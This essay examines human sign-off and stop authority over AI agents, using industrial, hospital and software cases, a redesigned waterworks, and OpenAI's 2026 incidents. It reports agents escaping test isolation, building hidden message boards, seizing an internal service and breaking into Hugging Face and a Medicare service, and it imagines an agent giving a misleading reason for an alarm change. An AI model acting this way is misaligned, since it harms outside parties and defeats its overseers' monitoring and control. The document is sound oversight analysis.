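On the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in July 1988, a day crew removed a safety valve from a pump and hadn't refitted it by evening. The platform had a permit system, and a permit for the valve work existed, but the night shift knew the pump was due for maintenance without knowing the valve was missing. When the other pump stopped, they started the one with the missing valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died.

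The American chemical rule requires employers to inform and train the affected operators, maintenance workers and contractors before starting up the changed part of the process, and to update the operating procedures. A full training course would be excessive for a temporary alarm setting, but the incoming controller should have to read and acknowledge a list of all changes still in force before taking over. The list should also include refused requests. Otherwise an agent refused by one controller could make the same request to a less suspicious one on the next shift.

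Someone also has to verify that the approved change took effect and did nothing else, without relying on the agent's report that it succeeded. If FirstEnergy's IT staff had tried to trigger an alarm after their restart, they could have found that the alarms were still frozen. The Air Force makes its two-person teams check a tamper seal immediately after installing it. The waterworks can read the new threshold from the alarm itself, then send the alarm a test signal just above that value.

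### What hospitals have measured

Hospitals have tested compulsory checks more thoroughly than most industries, although few of those checks involved approving a machine's decision. In 2007 and 2008, Haynes and colleagues introduced the World Health Organization's surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The operating team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. They reported in 2009 that deaths had fallen from 1.5 per cent of 3,733 patients to 0.8 per cent of 3,955, and complications from 11 to 7 per cent.

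A much larger study in Ontario found little change. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted a checklist. After adjustment, the death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, and chance could explain both differences. The result is compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. So the checklist may have reduced deaths in Ontario, but it almost certainly didn't halve them.

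Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements, or extra care from staff who knew researchers were watching, could account for part of their result. Ontario's patients were also already much less likely to die, which left less room for improvement. And Ontario's teams may not have actually used the checklist. Hospitals reported nearly full compliance, but in an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that this was the most likely explanation for Ontario's result.

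Haugen and colleagues (2015) supplied the missing comparison group in a Norwegian trial. Surgical specialties at two hospitals started using the checklist in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison. Complications occurred in 19.9 per cent of operations without the checklist and 11.5 per cent with it. The difference in deaths across the two hospitals was small enough to be due to chance. This is decent evidence that a checklist can reduce harm when hospitals introduce it carefully, but it doesn't show that a government can get the same result by requiring it.

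Double-checking of medicines is closer to a sign-off, because a second nurse approves a dose that a colleague has prepared. Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give more than 5,000 doses. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, reports that nurses did more than 90 per cent of the required double-checks but that only about 1 per cent of the checks were fully independent. Most were primed, meaning the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second. If a nurse holds up a syringe and says "five millilitres, yes?", the colleague is likely to see five millilitres. Primed checks did not significantly reduce errors.

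Westbrook and colleagues found fewer and less serious errors when nurses double-checked a drug voluntarily. This doesn't show that voluntary checks work better, because those nurses may have asked for help because they had a doubt, and the drugs and patients may also have differed.

To make a check independent, the second nurse should work from the original order, compare it with the prepared dose and see the first nurse's verification only afterwards. This is sensible, but the Australian study included too few independent checks to show how much they help. The wider literature has the same problem. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* attributes a 30 per cent lower risk of omitted doses to double-checking, but it also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies in that review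 hadn't defined independent checking or measured whether nurses did it.

A signature may also cover far fewer checks than the procedure requires. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which health workers looked for planted errors while giving an opioid, the typical participant completed one of the seven items in the double-check. Fewer than half checked the dosage, the most commonly completed item. Yet they typically identified or avoided six of the eight hazards, so they evidently caught most of them in some other way.

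### Approval from outside the team

Many software companies have required a board or senior manager outside the team to approve changes. DORA, a research programme now part of Google, studied this practice in its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report, using a survey of about 1,000 people. Organisations that required such approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group for software delivery, which DORA judges by speed, failed changes and recovery time. DORA found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes. People who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group.

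DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are harder to review and more likely to fail. It recommends review by a colleague while the work is under way, supported by automated tests. But the survey relied on self-reports, and a company with a fragile old system may set up an approval board because its changes keep failing. DORA's measure also rewards speed, so any process that adds delay tends to score badly, even if the delay is worth it for a chlorine alarm.

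Later DORA reports did not repeat the same test, but they did examine AI adoption. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2 per cent fall in the stability of software delivery, and again suspected that larger batches were the cause. In 2025, it linked AI to faster delivery but still to less stability. These findings are also correlations, but they fit the idea that reviewers do better with small changes.

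The results differ partly because the checkers did different things. A surgical team that uses the checklist properly stops work with the patient in front of it, and any member can raise a problem. A nurse who already knows a colleague's answer mostly hears it again. A change board reads a description of software that its members usually didn't write, so it has little chance of spotting a mistake the developers missed. A second safeguard adds most when it catches errors the first one misses, as the overlap between people and the automated check in Anthropic's experiment showed.

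A checklist might prevent surgery on the wrong side of the body, but such errors are so rare that the effect would barely show in the death rate, even across 200,000 operations. A single waterworks could likewise run for decades with too few poisonings to show whether its sign-off worked. It would have to measure something more frequent, such as how often controllers catch a bad request.

### Amazon's disputed rule

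After a series of outages, Amazon would require a senior engineer to sign off on all AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, The Decoder's summary of a March 2026 Financial Times report. An internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected a lot at once, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon already reviewed code, but the new rule added a separate approval when AI had been involved.

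Amazon disputed this. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the company's reply that the meeting was a regular weekly one, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Amazon also said that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Managers may have proposed the rule without adopting it, or adopted it in only one group, but neither account reports this. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents the extra reviews as fact without separate evidence.

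Wharton also quotes Amazon's explanation of the one AI-related incident, which was that an engineer acted on "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". If that is right, a rule limited to AI-written code would have missed it, though a rule for AI-assisted changes might have covered it if the engineer counted advice as assistance. But a senior engineer reviewing the change could have made the same mistake by trusting the same wiki. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have needed to see how the live system was set up.

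The reported rule also selects changes for senior approval by whether AI helped make them, which is a poor guide to the harm they could do. An AI-written correction to a help page needs less scrutiny than a hand-written change to the checkout. The rule could also produce a great many approval requests. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* cites a development lead who said AI generated 22 per cent of his organisation's production code, and the share of changes with some AI assistance is presumably higher. Bosch and his co-authors suggest that oversight out of proportion to an AI system's authority creates either risk or needless friction. Requiring senior approval for every AI-assisted change could create both, since overloaded reviewers would delay harmless changes and skim risky ones.

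### The waterworks, redesigned

The waterworks begins by removing the agent's permission to change alarm settings. The agent can still read every instrument and trim pump speeds within limits that the plant manager signs and must renew every three months. Any change to what an alarm detects, including changes to averaging as well as thresholds, now needs the controller's approval, and the plant measures each change from the last value a person approved.

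At 3 a.m., after the outlet alarm has sounded eleven times, the agent proposes raising the alarm's threshold. Before the controller sees the request to approve this change, she sees the night's readings from both chlorine sensors and a question about what she thinks is wrong. She types "pump?" and the request appears.

| What the controller sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Raise the high-chlorine alarm on the outlet sensor from 2.0 to 3.0 milligrams per litre until 7 a.m. | The agent |
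| Reason given: the sensor is probably faulty | The agent |
| Present setting: 2.0, which the day engineer approved on 4 March | The control system |
| At 3.0, ten of tonight's eleven alarms would not have sounded | The plant's data recorder |
| The second sensor, further down the pipe, also rose each time | The plant's data recorder |
| Last calibration: passed 12 days ago, with the technician's name; no check tonight | The maintenance record |
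| Way back: "restore" returns the setting to 2.0 in five seconds; last tested on Sunday | The control system |
| With no answer, the setting stays at 2.0 | The control system |

The controller can approve the request, refuse it, or shelve the alarm for fifteen minutes while she tests a sample by hand. A second alarm, set at 4.0, stays enabled throughout. She can also switch to the standby dosing pump without anyone's permission and call an on-call technician. She shelves the alarm, finds too much chlorine in the sample, switches pumps and refuses the request. At seven, the next controller has to acknowledge the refusal and the out-of-service pump before taking over.

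This design deals fairly well with three of the four ways the original approval could fail. The officer now sees the second sensor's readings whether or not the agent mentions them. A false claim about calibration appears beside a record that contradicts it, and the agent cannot directly change the alarm.

The controller can still approve without thinking. Limiting the number of requests and asking her a question first should help, but she might type anything into the box to get past it. The plant therefore sends each controller a false request about once a fortnight, built so that approving it changes nothing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Four controllers would get about a hundred tests a year. If they caught 80, the plant could estimate their true catch rate at roughly 72 to 88 per cent, assuming that the false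 requests were about as hard to spot as real ones.

A small town may not have the money for the second sensor and the on-call technician. The plant could first remove the agent's write access, add an expiry time and treat silence as a "no", all of which cost much less. If it then finds that its controllers miss most of the false requests, it should stop letting the agent propose threshold changes at night and leave those changes to the day engineer.

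## Who can approve and stop work inside AI companies

The controller at the redesigned waterworks can refuse a change, switch pumps and call for help on her own authority. Companies that build AI agents divide these powers between executives, who approve a model's release after hearing from advisers, and on-call engineers, who watch the company's agents during training and testing. In June 2026, on-call engineers at OpenAI let a hacking test continue. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test broke into another company's systems.

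### Who approves a new model

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from across the company reviews the safeguards. It can recommend release, further testing or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Above them, a Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee and the full board could delay a release. This procedure is separate from the joint board with Microsoft that Murati testified about.

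The procedure depends on OpenAI recognising that a model has reached one of the levels. After the July break-in, Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that on a plain reading the models involved had reached Critical. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about this. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named a different model as the first the company had placed at that level, which implies that it hadn't placed the July models there. If Johnson is right, OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards during the tests, but nobody outside the company had the authority to decide whether he was.

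OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It doesn't appear to have published a new version by the end of November. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves room for decisions that the group never sees.

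The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job was to see that the company followed the policy. Before releasing a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. Staff could report violations to the officer anonymously. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so some of these details may have changed.

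The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required internal committees, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, to approve a plan for dealing with any model that came close to a dangerous level of capability. A model that reached such a level also needed an approved safety case before general release, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. An update that September extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

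A named officer is easier to identify and hold accountable than a council, but also easier to pressure. In all three companies, the people who made the decision worked for the company that wanted to release the model. These policies mainly cover milestones in a model's lifecycle. OpenAI's agents did their damage between milestones, when the important decision was whether to stop a test that was already running.

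### What OpenAI's on-call staff knew

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The following sequence comes from the technical report on the incident that OpenAI published in August.

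| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the incident in July don't learn the significance of this |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious network activity, and responders trace it to agents in a hacking test who are using a message board | On-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
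| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control of an internal service | They take the service offline, revoke the agents' credentials and start repairs |
| 7 July | The repaired service is running | Hacking tests resume |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI doesn't detect that agents have reached the internet again and broken into Hugging Face | The tests continue |
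| 17 July | Hugging Face has announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual use of internal credentials | Staff investigate and begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Staff find evidence linking the agents to the break-in | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and starts containment |

All three alerts came at a weekend, when on-call staff were presumably handling much of the work.

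On 27 June those staff knew that something had been probing the network and that agents had built themselves a message board. They also had an innocent explanation, because OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, and a hacking test is likely to produce suspicious network activity. OpenAI doesn't say in its report whether the on-call staff knew that colleagues had seen agents on the internet a month earlier. If they knew, letting the test run is hard to defend. Otherwise, they lacked a fact they needed, and they are to blame for that only if they had some reason to ask.

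The leaders who handled the next alert, eight days later, apparently knew less than the on-call staff had. According to OpenAI, they didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating. They saw a compromised service, so they closed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. Agents had set up another by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed.

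The decision to resume the tests on 7 July may have mattered more than the decision not to stop them in June. By then, people at OpenAI had seen forbidden internet access, unauthorised coordination and the takeover of an internal service. Anyone who knew about all three would have had good reason not to restart the tests. But as at FirstEnergy before the blackout, nobody seems to have put the facts together. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart or what that person had been told.

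It is also unclear whether the on-call staff had stop authority, the recognised power to halt work without someone else's agreement. OpenAI writes that they "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", which suggests that someone else would have decided. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff themselves determined that it was not required. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart, so the old rules were probably not clear enough. But responders took a service offline on 5 July and began stopping the tests soon after they investigated the alert of 19 July, so someone could evidently act quickly once staff saw the danger. The delay was therefore probably due more to missing information than to a lack of authority.

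The power to stop a system is much less useful if nobody has a complete list of where it is running. Even with full authority, staff had trouble stopping everything. By 23 July they reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible, but they then found another copy in light use. They shut it down on 29 July, nine days after linking the agents to Hugging Face.

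OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have", which is closer to an admission of fault. Neither document explains why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, and the blog post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes the technical report for including essentially none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, an outsider can't tell whether the staff on 27 June were careless, badly informed or following a procedure that required them to continue.

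### A new default for the person on call

Monitoring software at OpenAI now examines the models' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. The main change for duty staff is that OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the work if they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

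Under the new rule, duty staff need a reason to continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop. The rule would probably have changed the outcome that day, because the alert was real and half an hour's work was very unlikely to have shown otherwise. But people still had to order the pause OpenAI described in August. OpenAI was still building a system to end a test if nobody answered the page, so an unanswered page would not yet stop a test automatically.

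Together, the two limits allow up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause. That would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took just under 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control across several groups of machines, but faster agents could do more in an hour.

By November the company had also made stopping easier. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission before producing any output. Once someone orders a stop, output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails. Staff should no longer need nine days to find the last copy, provided no job runs outside the system.

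CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated system decides to stop the job. OpenAI has automated at least one of these decisions. Work now stops if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. This suits an automatic stop because a model in an isolated test should not be online.

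OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying the July activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors with this incident in mind, so they were more likely to catch it than something new.

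A second escape, in September, is better evidence because nobody knew about it in advance. Monitoring flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家.

Both cases show that the alert would arrive, but the main problem on 27 June came after an alert had arrived, when people investigated it and let the test run. The 30-minute rule is meant to prevent a repeat, but if most pages are false alarms, staff may come to read "conclusively" as "probably". CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't published how many false alerts have led to a stop. Without such figures, it is hard to judge how much approval fatigue the job creates.

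### Three months before Canberra knew

At about 4 a.m. Canberra time on Friday 19 June (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent broke into a reporting service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes its timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released in parliament in November at a senator's request. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, following a review of billions of past agent runs. The company didn't tell anyone in Australia for another 29 days.

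On 10 September it sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to the inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency's security team found the email during a daily check of the inbox on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Testing began on 14 September, and Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" the same day. The team confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

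The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on about 19 September, nine days after the email. Several of the offices one would expect to coordinate a response had therefore been unaware of it for three months, and OpenAI had known for more than five weeks of that time. Once government staff knew, they worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

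Both sides were slow. The Australian government took nine days, partly over a weekend, to pass the news up from an inbox, and OpenAI took more than three times as long to send an email. OpenAI may have spent some of the month checking what the agent had done, and it said in the email that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or credentials. If that is correct, the harm was small, which may explain the delay. But OpenAI made that judgement alone, about someone else's computer, and the owner couldn't check it without knowing about the break-in. In July, by contrast, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day that it found the link.

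The email was fairly open, stating that an OpenAI model had read internal files and settings and created a test file on the server. But whoever checks a public inbox for vulnerability reports expects to read about weaknesses that someone could exploit, and "vulnerability" isn't the obvious word for one that an agent had already exploited. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. A phone call would have reached McDonald, the responsible officer, directly.

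The law didn't clearly require such a call. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document on how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California act requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office, normally within 15 days of discovering it. The definition mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, and a report to California wouldn't reach the owner of a server in Canberra. The Medicare incident has since strengthened the Australian government's case for its own AI safety law, which it hopes to introduce in 2027.

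### Safety cases, evaluators and auditors

Most of the other changes of late 2026 concern what a company must show before it continues work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because the way new abilities appear in AI models makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

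Six weeks later, OpenAI said that every research job involving agents must link to an approved safety case. This is stronger than a written policy, because Control Room can refuse to run a job that lacks one. However, the software can check only that an approved document exists, so somebody still has to judge whether it is any good. OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration, which suggests that many of the approved ones fall short of what an aviation regulator would accept. If researchers need a safety case for each new experiment, approvers could also end up skimming them.

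On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements allowing four organisations that study AI systems (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to work inside the company as outside evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will get access to some internal resources, such as unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to test, among other things, whether a model could work against its developers without the safeguards detecting it.

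In September, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give evaluators the same access as employees, which is more than OpenAI's current arrangement provides. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by HeadTopics, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

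In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Some of Apollo's terms are reasonable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

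That restriction would matter in a case like the one in July. An evaluator would have to ask the people on call why the test continued on 27 June, or read what they wrote to each other at the time. If OpenAI declined to confirm their account, Apollo could report the refusal but might not be able to report why the test continued.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Under the accord, which the Associated Press reported is voluntary, companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI already had a board committee, so that provision changes little for the company. OpenAI says the work of its new evaluators supports its commitments under the accord.

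An outside auditor could check records directly, whereas the committee depends heavily on what executives report to it. OpenAI's former directors have described how badly that dependence can fail. An auditor could pick ten past alerts, ask for the records and check who had learned of each one. This might have revealed that the responsible leaders weren't receiving the observations of May and June. The check would work only if the auditor chose the alerts, and it would help the next duty officer more than one already facing an alert.

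None of the reported terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a training run or delay a release. Evaluators can make a bad decision more embarrassing, which may be enough to change the decision when a company cares about its reputation and has time to respond.

### Inside judgement and outside authority

OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping these decisions inside the company. Its staff know the systems and can stop a job in under a minute, whereas an outside official would first have to understand what the job was. Methods for making safety cases are also immature, so a regulator who demanded a full one today might get a long document that proves little.

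OpenAI has also stopped its own work, which suggests that it probably doesn't care only about speed. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, linked the Hugging Face incident to an urgent effort to strengthen the company's safeguards. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release and kept its largest planned run on hold, which it said brought significant costs and delays. It then stopped work for 11 days in September.

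Critics reply that each pause came after something had gone wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that safety researchers had spent years urging governments to ensure AI companies had adequate controls, but people often dismissed their predictions as hypothetical. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims, and the 80 incidents may vary greatly in seriousness. But the July incident alone shows that OpenAI's internal process could miss several warnings in a row.

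The critics also object to a company deciding whether it has crossed its own limits, which seems to be their best point. OpenAI defined "Critical", judged which models met the definition and declined to discuss the July models with a reporter. Its judgement may have been correct, but it had a strong commercial interest in the answer, and so did everyone with the authority to overrule it.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that leading developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to РБК-Україна's Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI argued that common rules would keep careful companies from losing out to careless ones. This partly supports the case against relying on each company's own judgement, since a company that stops work alone is at a disadvantage.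 The proposal, as reported, does not specify who would decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

Stopping work has to be fast, and a mistaken stop usually does little harm, so the person on call should be able to do it without asking anyone. Restarting after a serious incident can nearly always wait a few days, which is long enough for someone outside the team, and perhaps outside the company, to review the evidence. Similarly, operators of American nuclear reactors can shut them down on their own authority, but after a serious event the regulator can hold up the restart.

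OpenAI resumed its tests within two days of the discovery on 5 July that someone had taken over an internal service. An outside reviewer might also have missed the danger, especially if nobody mentioned the message board. But a reviewer with the power to block the restart would have had a reason to ask for every alert from the previous two months before approving it, and the staff on call on 27 June could have described what they found.
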